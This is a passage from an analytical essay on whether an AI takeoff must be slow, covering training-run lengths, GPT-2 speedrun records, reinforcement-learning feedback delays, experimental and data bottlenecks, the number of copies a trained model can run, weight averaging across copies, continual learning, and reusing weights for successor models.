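Developers may also have other reasons to stop. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, tested Epoch AI's model against real training runs and challenged it. A reply to the post accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still defended about a year as a rough upper limit as long as chips and methods improve at their recent pace. That seems reasonable, since Epoch AI's argument can show why nobody should train for three years without explaining why a company chose four months over six.

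### A training run and a human upbringing

A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. By comparison, a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights might train on 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words, in 100 days. Training it would take much less computation than training Grok 4 did.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 20 years | 100 days |
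| Words in total | 220 million | 7.5 trillion |
| Words per day | 30,000 | 75 billion |
| Computation | perhaps 6 × 10²³ operations | 3 × 10²⁵ operations |

The model needs about 34,000 times as many words as the person but finishes 73 times sooner, because it takes in 2.5 million times as many words per day.

The estimate of the person's computation is the least certain. It assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the true number could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. The word counts also leave out everything a person sees, touches and tries, and whatever evolution built into the brain.

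Even so, the comparison weakens the argument that AI must take years to train because people take years to educate. If an education takes as much computation as a brain performs in twenty years, the chips in this example could do it in about two days. If the brain does a hundred times more computation than assumed, they would need seven months. People take twenty years because each person has only one brain, which runs at a fixed speed and takes in a few words per second.

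People learn from far less text than the trillions of words that models now need, so that amount is probably not the minimum. Nobody yet knows how to train a model on as little text as a person gets, but a method that closed even part of the gap would shorten training a great deal, unless it needed far more computation per word.

### Speed records for GPT-2

The time needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, and public contests record this well. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 Google chips, for about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Training to this level thus became about 600 times cheaper in seven years, or 2.5 times cheaper each year.

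Karpathy's nanochat project keeps a public *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. The record on it fell to 2.76 hours within a week, and the code-summary site RepoPilot lists a time of 1.65 hours for 14 March.

Better chips account for part of that gain. An older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, keeps the hardware fixed at eight H100s. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a target loss on a fixed collection of text. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

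At face value, this is more than a sixfold gain every year, but much of it came from catching up with existing work. METR credits techniques that contestants took directly from existing papers and software with a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work with 3.0, and new inventions with only 1.6. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, measured from 2019 instead and found that the computation needed for a model of this size fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Gundlach also found that nearly all the speedup within the contest came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

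AI systems have begun to contribute to this progress. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged the ideas in these four records to be fairly shallow, but no shallower than many recent human ideas. One agent spotted a setting that the program had silently ignored for months.

Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes, so it measures the part of training that extra chips can't shorten. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on it, the starting recipe needs 3,290 steps and the best human entry needs 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced the count to 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap.

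These contests may exaggerate how fast training times are falling for large models. Contestants tune their programs to one small model and one target, and some of their tricks work only at that size. Training on eight chips in a single machine also involves far fewer communication problems and breakdowns than training on a hundred thousand.

But tests on small models can also understate progress. The largest gains in efficiency have come from methods whose benefits grow with scale, and a model of 124 million weights is too small to show them. Muon, which was invented for the contest, did transfer to larger models, and Chinese developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach compared models of 124 million and 1.5 billion weights and found similar speedups, slightly greater for the smaller one, but leading models are hundreds of times larger than either.

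Broader estimates for language models suggest faster progress than Gundlach's 1.6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three such estimates, in which the computation needed for a fixed ability halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take 25 to 35 days on the same chips a year later.

Leading developers have used better methods and extra chips to build more capable models rather than to finish sooner, so their training runs have grown longer over the same years. Matching last year's best model may take a few weeks of training, but surpassing every existing model still takes months.

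## Learning that must wait for the outside world

The calculations about training runs assume that the training data already exist. Sometimes they don't, because the events they would record haven't happened yet, and then more chips may not help. A company that launches a product in February can't know in March whether people will still be buying it at Christmas. Hawkins's point about experience is hardest to answer in such cases.

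People have already written down much of what an AI system needs to know, from the melting point of copper to the wording of tax law. A model can learn this as fast as its chips can process text. A computer can work out other things on its own, such as whether a proof is valid, whether a program passes its tests or which move wins a game of Go. Only trials on real materials or people can settle the remaining questions.

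Many steps in drug development must wait for results from the outside world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives typical times: days to weeks to make a molecule, weeks to months to test whether it is toxic, years for clinical trials, and decades to observe long-term effects. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, doubts that reasoning alone could replace waiting for these results. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

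Simulations can come to replace some physical trials. A car maker can test a new frame in a simulated crash, but only because engineers crashed enough real cars to check the simulation. No simulation of the human body is good enough yet to replace a drug trial.

### Feedback on long tasks

Waiting is also a problem within training. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring each attempt at a task, and if an attempt lasts a week, the score comes a week after the start. A later attempt benefits from that score only if it begins after the weights have changed, so the waits add up:

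| Length of each attempt | 20 successive updates | 200 successive updates |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20 hours | 8 days |
| One day | 20 days | 6.6 months |
| One week | 4.6 months | 3.8 years |

A developer with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many week-long attempts at once. That would help, especially on hard tasks. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* points out that more attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds and gives the model something to learn from. If 1% of attempts succeed, ten attempts will probably all fail, while 500 will almost certainly include a success. But each update would still have to wait a week for the attempts to finish, so the model would get only 20 updates in 20 weeks.

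Running more attempts in parallel can lengthen the wait, because an update often needs the scores of the whole group. In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), seven of eight attempts finished within 148 seconds, but the update had to wait 470 seconds for the eighth. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of finishing within an hour, the chance that all of them will is about 66% for a group of eight and about 4% for a group of 64.

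Long attempts also yield little information for the computation they use. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information gained from the longest chains of reasoning at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, expected such delays to slow AI progress, because a model might have to work at a computer for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. A year later, progress was still fast, and Patel used the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* to offer a prize for an explanation. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that fixing a few bad bugs may save more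 computation than longer tasks add. He also thinks that models got better at long tasks partly by becoming more persistent, which needn't take much extra computation. Either effect could have outweighed the delay without removing it.

Another part of the explanation is that a machine can quickly finish a task that takes a person a long time. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can do by how long they take people, as David Rein of METR stresses in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview. A programming job that takes a person several days might take a model two hours, in which case the feedback comes after two hours.

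Developers have also found ways to wait less. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, trained a very large Qwen model at the Chinese company Alibaba to build whole software projects from written descriptions. For most projects, the slowest attempt in the group took at least four hours. If every update had waited four hours for a fresh group, 48 updates would have taken 192 hours. They took 75 hours, compared with 91 and 135 hours under two older ways of scheduling the same work, and the model's score rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. The training system started some attempts early, made several updates before passing new weights to the copy of the model attempting the tasks, and switched idle chips from attempting tasks to adjusting weights.

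The drawback is that the model then learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. Other researchers have found that training collapses once the attempts are too outdated, although a statistical correction can keep training stable. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing this finding.

A developer can also stop an attempt early and score whatever the model has done so far. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents this way, capping attempts at two hours of calculated running time and gradually raising the cap to just over five hours across 200 updates. During training, the system's score on EdgeBench, which allowed it 12 hours to work, rose from 8.1% to 18.9%, so a model can improve at long tasks by practising on shorter ones. The teams also reached scores similar to a single agent's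 in about a third of the time, because they could divide the work within one attempt.

Early scoring works only when unfinished work has a meaningful score. A half-written program may pass half its tests, and an investment portfolio has a value every day. But a drug trial stopped after a week shows almost nothing about survival after five years.

### Luuk's simulation

In November 2026, Luuk published a simulation of how much a more intelligent researcher gains when each test takes a fixed time. The simulated agent faces 100 real hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. The harder versions add 900 useless ones. The agent picks a hypothesis, tests it, and keeps it if it improves the overall result.

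Intelligence here means skill at choosing what to test. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If r is the share of available hypotheses that would prove useful, then:

chance of a useful test = β + (1 − β) × r

The speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of two agents' chances:

speed-up = [β₁ + (1 − β₁) × r] ÷ [β₂ + (1 − β₂) × r]

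Luuk calls an agent with β = 0.9 superintelligent and one with β = 0.1 regular. If half the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast as the regular one, because guessing works well. If 1% are useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. The speed-up cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, however hard the problem is.

Luuk then ran the simulation 100 times for each kind of agent. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital case and 100 units in the physical case. The average times to find every available improvement were:

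| Agent | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

Most of the gap between 9.4 and 902 comes from Luuk's decision to make physical tests 100 times as slow; the perfect chooser took 96 times as long. (The physical problems also had more interactions between hypotheses.) The perfect chooser needs about nine tests, and greater intelligence doesn't make any of them quicker. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest structural assumption and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation leaves out.

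The agent also tests only one hypothesis at a time. Luuk replies that parallel experiments produce more results but often don't produce any single result sooner. That is true, but the regular agent makes nearly 90 physical tests, and most of them are failures that it could have run side by side. With ten laboratories, it might remove much of its disadvantage. But neither more laboratories nor more intelligence would shorten a series of tests in which each depends on the result of the one before.

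Required approvals have a similar effect. Luuk modelled official sign-off by making ten key hypotheses in the digital case take 20 times as long to test. The superintelligent agent's time rose from 10.5 to 51.5 units, while the regular agent's rose only from 90 to 146 because it was already wasting so much time on bad guesses.

The simulation can't show whether takeoff would be fast or slow, because its units of time have no fixed length. The perfect chooser solves the physical problem in 38 days if a unit is an hour, but in two and a half years if it is a day. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work could go very fast.

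### Speeding up experiments

Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that the time an experiment takes depends partly on who designs it. An engineer studying how to make a chip might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a more intelligent experimenter might get the same information from tiny experiments that finish much sooner. Working at the scale of nanometres could speed up many other processes.

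Loosemore and Goertzel also point to the job market. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. If laboratories are short of scientists, it is unlikely that they have already found every way to speed up their experiments.

This is a good reason to expect many experiments to go faster, but it doesn't show how much faster they could go. Even if most could be sped up a hundredfold, a project would still have to wait for the few that couldn't. The essay partly accepts this. It repeats the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in one month, and allows that some crucial experiments may be similarly hard to speed up.

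The essay also doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion must be quick. A climb to a thousand times human ability would count as one even if it took a century. In a comment published with the 2012 version by Loosemore and Goertzel, the futurist Peter Bishop complained that they never said what rate would be explosive. Their conclusion could therefore be right even if takeoff is slow.

### Shortages of data

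AI might also have to wait because nobody has yet collected the examples it needs. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, concludes that this would slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster through better methods, on roughly the same hardware.

Forethought is least worried about a shortage in the quantity of data. Better methods reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

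Improving the quality of training data is harder. Developers now get better data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, or by having models rebuild software that people have already written. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer than usual.

New methods create a further problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because they have trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such literature to train on, and a few papers by the inventor won't be enough while models still need far more examples than people do. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on ones it invents, until it has written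 many examples or learned to need fewer.

Forethought expects progress to accelerate anyway, because it thinks these handicaps would be about the same at every stage. Suppose four improvements in a row would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months. The total rises from 22.5 months to about 34, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before.

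The argument fails if the handicap grows with each improvement. If the four improvements took 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long as they otherwise would, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives plausible reasons to expect a steady handicap, but no measurements. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The best reply comes from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Reed argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn on the job, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips for them. Even an AI that learns from very few examples needs some, and much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends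 on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Transformer also mentions Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison of self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that mastered chess in four hours. Self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because safety limits how fast a car can practise on real roads.

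Reed's chip example is weaker than it looks, because a software intelligence explosion doesn't need new chips. Reed's point about judging ideas is stronger, and Forethought agrees that little data exists on this skill and that the shortage may delay the automation of AI research. But that delay would come before the takeoff. Once AI research is automated, an AI company can watch its own systems do research, see where they fail and create training examples to correct those failures.

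Other jobs would take longer, since AI companies have less access to them. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their work, which would yield over 300 years of experience in four months. The recordings would cover most of what happens in an ordinary working day, but they would not include any five-year project from start to finish.

### Is AI research fast or slow?

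Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* gives science and robotics as typical examples of work whose feedback takes hours or days. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, but its feedback can also be slow because many of its experiments are long computations. Training a small model can take minutes, while the agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* took ten days to reproduce one published result. Epoch AI notes that researchers can work for months before they get any sign of whether they chose a good direction.

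These waits can shrink as methods improve, unlike the ageing of steel. In the ten-day project, a large model still took 958 seconds per training step after three work sessions, none of which had found the cause. Another session, with closer direction, diagnosed the problem and cut the time to 180 seconds. This made later experiments with that model about five times as fast, a kind of speedup that Luuk's simulation excludes.

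Some questions in AI research depend on the outside world, such as how millions of people will use a new model or whether a new chip will last. AI could make a lot of progress on software without answering them. But it would still have to confirm its discoveries, one at a time if each built on the last. Confirming ten such discoveries would take ten days if each needed a one-day experiment, but more than three years if each needed a four-month training run.

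## Copying a trained system and pooling what the copies learn

Training a system can take months, but a developer can copy the result in minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a file of two terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second moves that file in under three minutes, whether the training lasted a week or twenty years.

Each person has to be educated separately, so schooling 140,000 people for twenty years each takes 2.8 million years of study. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that this justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen.

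### How many copies the training chips can run

The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards, so the training run itself gives a first estimate of the number of copies. Take a model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for every token:

computation for training = 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If training took 100 days, the chips did about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. Running the model takes only two operations per weight for each token, because it doesn't require computing gradients. At 2 × 10¹² operations per token, the same chips can produce about 7 million tokens a second. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, the chips can run about 140,000 copies.

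The number of weights cancels out, because a larger model needs proportionally more chips both to train and to run:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

To train a model of the same size on ten times as much text in the same time, a developer needs ten times as many chips, which can then run ten times as many copies. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* builds on this relationship. If developers reach human-level AI through a huge, expensive training run rather than better methods, they will have more AI researchers running the next day, and takeoff may be faster.

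The figure of 140,000 is too high, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic when running a model than when training one. They have to keep fetching the weights and each copy's context from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running a model achieve 5% to 30% of their peak speed. If training achieved 40%, the number of copies falls to between 17,000 and 104,000.

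A copy may also do more or less work than a person. The chips in the example produce 600 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the chips' output would equal the thinking of 2.5 million people. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the chips would do the work of only 75,000 to 750,000 people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only the tasks that AI could already do.

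Some forecasts are much higher. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once human-level AI arrives. Longer reasoning reduces the number of copies a developer can run. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation to do its job, the developer can run only a hundredth as many, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains, so the 140,000 copies would become 1,400.

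Running the copies also takes chips that could be used to train their successor. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI laboratories might use about 60% of their computation to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. With 30% of the chips in the example, another training run of the same size would take 333 days instead of 100. Inference Magazine also argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a laboratory short of computation for experiments should run no copies at all. That goes too far, because an AI researcher with ordinary ideas could still find a bug that would otherwise have ruined a month-long experiment.

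Identical researchers may also waste effort. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* suggested that copies searching the same literature would follow up the same references, and that a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that 100 times as many copies of one researcher produce only 10 times as much research. At that rate, 140,000 copies would produce about 370 times as much as one. The assumption is only a guess, and developers could give copies different instructions and reading lists, but 140,000 copies may still produce less than 140,000 independent scientists would.

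### The "train vs. test" argument

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, describes the "train vs. test" argument that running many copies could cause a sudden jump. Developers use computation to search for a good design, train a system with that design, and run it. If searching takes far more computation than training, and training far more than running, then developers who find a design for human-level AI will already own enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. The world could go from no human-level AI systems to hundreds of thousands within days.

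AI Impacts concludes that easy copying can magnify a jump that has some other cause, but can hardly create one. Almost every product takes much more work to develop than to reproduce, and software is especially easy to copy. When a company writes a better audio player, millions of people can install it, but each of them already has one that is slightly worse, so the new copies make only a small difference.

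Paul Christiano made a similar reply in a 2018 essay on takeoff speed, arguing that before anyone can train a very powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. He added that if a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and make enormous profits for six months.

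The gain from switching to a new model depends on how good the previous one was. Suppose the chips in the example had been running an older model that did 90% as much useful work per copy. Switching to the new one raises total output by 11%. If the older model could do none of this work, the switch adds 140,000 workers at once, even though the number of copies is the same in both cases.

Yudkowsky disputed Christiano's reply in an exchange published on LessWrong (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He noted that *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse human, and argued that small differences in design can have huge effects once they cross a threshold. His example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each round of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after 10,000 rounds, whereas at 1.001 it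 grows about 22,000-fold.

AI research could have a threshold of this kind. If AI does 95% of the work and people must do the rest, people can produce at most 20 times as much research as before. At 99%, the limit is 100 times as much. At 100%, people no longer limit the pace, and the number of copies matters much more. So the last small improvement could have a large effect, as Yudkowsky expects. But research would already have sped up a lot by then, as Christiano expects, unless AI went from doing little of the work to doing all of it in one generation.

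Language models have so far fitted the reply by AI Impacts and Christiano fairly well. Developers have released a long series of models, each mostly taking over work from a somewhat weaker predecessor on much the same chips. The reply gets weaker as the time between generations grows. If a laboratory needed five years to train each new model, the copies would replace a system developed five years earlier, and the jump in ability would be larger.

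### More workers or better workers

*Train once, deploy many* combines the number of workers and their quality in one formula:

output = constant × computation for running × (computation for training)ᶜ

The exponent *c* measures how much more training computation raises the output of each unit of running computation. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. If *c* is exactly 1, a developer who doubles the chips used for running gets twice the output, because twice as many copies are at work, and one who also doubles the computation used for training gets four times the output.

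The two doublings take very different amounts of time because extra copies start work as soon as the chips are ready, while a better model has to finish training first. Hawkins's objection therefore applies only to the doubling that requires a better model. A company could multiply its AI workforce by ten in a week, but every copy would make the same mistakes until the next model arrived.

According to the formula, enough copies of a weak model can match any number of copies of a strong one. Epoch AI warns that this holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* estimates that the world will always have enough chips to get at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it can afford to train, or about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. That is far more than the number of human AI researchers, so AI might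 overtake people's total contribution to AI research while each copy was still a worse researcher than a person. The copies would make up the difference by thinking for longer, splitting problems into small pieces, and generating many solutions and choosing the best.

This works well for a computer program, because tests can show which version runs, but it works badly if none of the copies can recognize a good answer.

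### How copies combine what they learn

Copying a trained system adds workers, and those workers could also improve if each learned something different and shared it with the others. Muehlhauser used this idea in his reply to Hawkins. Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a co-winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) compares how brains and digital computers share knowledge. What a brain has learned depends on the quirks of its own cells, so its connection strengths would be useless in another brain. A person can pass on knowledge only by speaking, writing or demonstrating, and a pupil must learn to produce similar results, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital computers can run exactly the same model on different hardware, so thousands of copies can train on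 different data and average the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns from all of it.

According to Stellar Moments' summary, *AI and Our Future* (2026), Hinton said in a January 2026 lecture in Hobart, Australia, that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information, while two digital systems can share a billion bits by averaging their weights. The ratio is ten million to one. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he put the amount shared at about a trillion bits for copies with a trillion connections.

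Averaging fits easily into ordinary training, which already changes each weight according to its average effect over a batch of examples. With three copies, one step works like this:

1. Every copy starts with identical weights. One particular weight, say, is 0.50.
2. Each copy studies its own examples and works out how it would change that weight. The first copy's examples call for +0.03, the second's for +0.01 and the third's for −0.01.
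3. The copies exchange these numbers and average them, which gives +0.01.
4. Every copy changes the weight to 0.51. They do the same for all the other weights, so they are still identical and can start again.

With the ordinary training rule, this gives exactly the same result as one model studying all the examples together, because the slope of the average loss is the average of the individual slopes. Developers routinely use this method in large training runs when they divide a batch among groups of chips. Hinton considers it one reason why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

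The limits on large batches also apply, because a thousand copies that pool their changes at every step are learning from one batch a thousand times as large. Once that batch is well above the critical size, using ten times as many copies would hardly reduce the number of steps. The larger group would still learn from a wider range of experience, which helps if a rare but important event turns up in only one copy's share.

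Hinton's figures overstate the advantage because they count the data sent rather than the knowledge gained. Suppose a copy reads a million words. At Hinton's 100 bits a sentence and 15 words to a sentence, that is about 7 million bits. Sending the changes to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 16 trillion bits. Sending the other copies the text would be far quicker. But with the averaged changes, they don't have to study the text themselves, which is a large benefit when thousands of copies have each done a different month's work.

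### Why separate lessons are hard to merge

Averaging at every step requires very fast connections. On the 100-gigabit link, sending the trillion-weight model's changes would take nearly three minutes after each step. Copies scattered across the world would have to learn separately and merge their weights later. This can work over short periods. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, groups of chips take about 500 training steps on their own between exchanges. In the original tests, the resulting model was about as good as one trained in the usual way.

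Merging gets harder as the copies drift apart, because a network's output depends on how its weights combine. For example, a tiny network might multiply two weights to produce an answer that should be 6. If one copy learns the weights 3 and 2 and another learns 2 and 3, both are correct, and averaging their weights gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which is nearly right. After longer separate training, one copy might have 6 and 1 and the other 1 and 6. Both are still correct, but averaging now gives 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, about twice the right answer.

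Averaging can also dilute what a single copy has learned. If one copy out of a thousand learns to read an unusual kind of medical scan, and the others don't change the weights involved, averaging shrinks its changes to a thousandth of their size. This matters less during ordinary training, because the examples keep pushing the weights in the same direction at later steps. If the copies are merged only once, at the end of a year, there are no later steps to make up for the dilution. Adding the changes instead of averaging them preserves rare lessons, but it exaggerates any lesson that all thousand copies learned.

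Some lessons also contradict each other. A copy that works for an American company learns that 4/5 means 5 April, and one that works in London learns that it means 4 May. Each is right for its own employer, so the merged model needs to learn when each rule applies, which neither copy had any reason to learn.

A single model can have a similar problem, called catastrophic forgetting, when it learns one thing after another. The same weights support many skills, so training on new material can damage skills the model already has. Developers largely avoid this in pretraining by mixing all kinds of text together. A model that learns on the job has to learn from tasks in the order they arrive, so a month of preparing tax returns might make it worse at chemistry. Mixing old examples into the new ones helps, but it takes extra computation and only works if someone has kept the old data.

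### Can models learn on the job?

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning while in use. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and measured how well it still answered general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they adjusted all of its weights, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation. Their own method gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact used unusually heavily. With this method the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. That is a big improvement, but a system that lost a tenth of its general knowledge with each batch of new facts would soon become much less useful.

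Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that a model forgets less when it learns a task by reinforcement learning than when it learns by copying example answers, even if it ends up equally good at the task. In reinforcement learning the model practises on its own attempts, so its behaviour stays closer to what it was before. This is encouraging for learning on the job, which is also mostly trial and error.

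Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that a system has to keep updating its knowledge because the world is vastly more complex than any system that tries to understand it. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. But the best-known tests of continual backprop measured whether a network could keep learning new tasks, which it can do while forgetting old ones.

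Dwarkesh Patel considers continual learning the main ability that today's models lack. In the 2025 essay that predicted slower progress on long tasks, he compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play without ever having practised. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

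Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less worried when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He thought broad training and what a model can learn from a very long context might be enough for most of what people want from AI, and that developers might solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. A copy that starts work at a company can read the equivalent of several long books about that company in minutes, and can keep a file of notes for the next copy.

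Notes take little computation to write, but a model must process them again each time it uses them. Each reading takes two operations per weight for every token, while training on the notes once takes six, so training should take less computation if more than three copies need them. In practice, a model rarely remembers a text after training on it once, and developers can store the results of reading a file and reuse them, so notes remain worthwhile for many more than three copies. Notes work well for facts and instructions, such as which manager approves expenses, but much less well for skills that people can't fully put into words, like those in Patel's example.

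A developer can also update the weights at regular intervals, such as once a month. It collects the most useful work from all its copies, mixes in older examples to limit forgetting, trains one model on everything and sends out the new weights. Because one model does all the learning, nobody has to merge thousands of separate versions. However, a lesson learned on the first of the month reaches the other copies about four weeks later. That delay would matter a great deal in a two-month takeoff but hardly at all in a ten-year one. Customers would also have to let the developer train on their work, and many companies would refuse to share the knowledge that makes them better than their competitors.

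If continual learning arrives, Patel expects copies of one model to work in every occupation and combine what they learn, so that a single system in effect learns every job at once. He thinks such a system could quickly become superintelligent without further advances in methods. If he is right, large gains in ability would not require a successor system, which would contradict one of the premises of Hawkins's argument. The system would still have to wait for results that extra copies can't speed up, such as which tax returns the tax office rejects.

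## Building a successor from the old system's weights

Hawkins's argument holds only if every successor has to learn from scratch. If developers can start a successor from the old system's weights, much of its learning is already done. How well this works depends on how much the new design differs from the old one.

### Training the same network further

The easiest way to build a successor is to keep training the old system without changing its design. The successor keeps most of the old system's knowledge, and the developer only has to do the extra training.

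Reusing the old system's pretrained weights can save a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. On those figures, a developer could post-train the same pretrained model a hundred times for the price of pretraining a new one. The saving shrinks as developers put more computation into post-training, which newer reinforcement learning methods have made worthwhile. If post-training costs as much as pretraining, reusing the pretrained model only halves the total cost.

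The developer can change the data, the optimizer and the way of scoring answers, but has to keep the same layers, connections and number of weights.

### Enlarging a network without changing its answers

Developers often want a successor to be bigger than the old system, but adding units with random weights feeds noise into the rest of the network and damages what it has learned. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to enlarge a network so that it gives exactly the same answers as the original until it is trained further.

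Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, or passes on zero if the total is negative. Take a tiny network with two units, A and B, and inputs of 2 and 1:

- A = (1 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 5
- B = (2 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 3
- output = (2 × A) + (4 × B) = 10 + 12 = 22

To add a third unit, the developer splits B in two. Both halves get B's incoming weights of 2 and −1, so both produce 3. B's outgoing weight of 4 becomes 2 for each half:

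- output = (2 × 5) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 3) = 22

The output also stays the same for any other input. But the two halves are identical, so ordinary training would keep changing them in the same way and the extra unit would add nothing. The developer therefore adds a little random noise to one half so that the two can learn different things.

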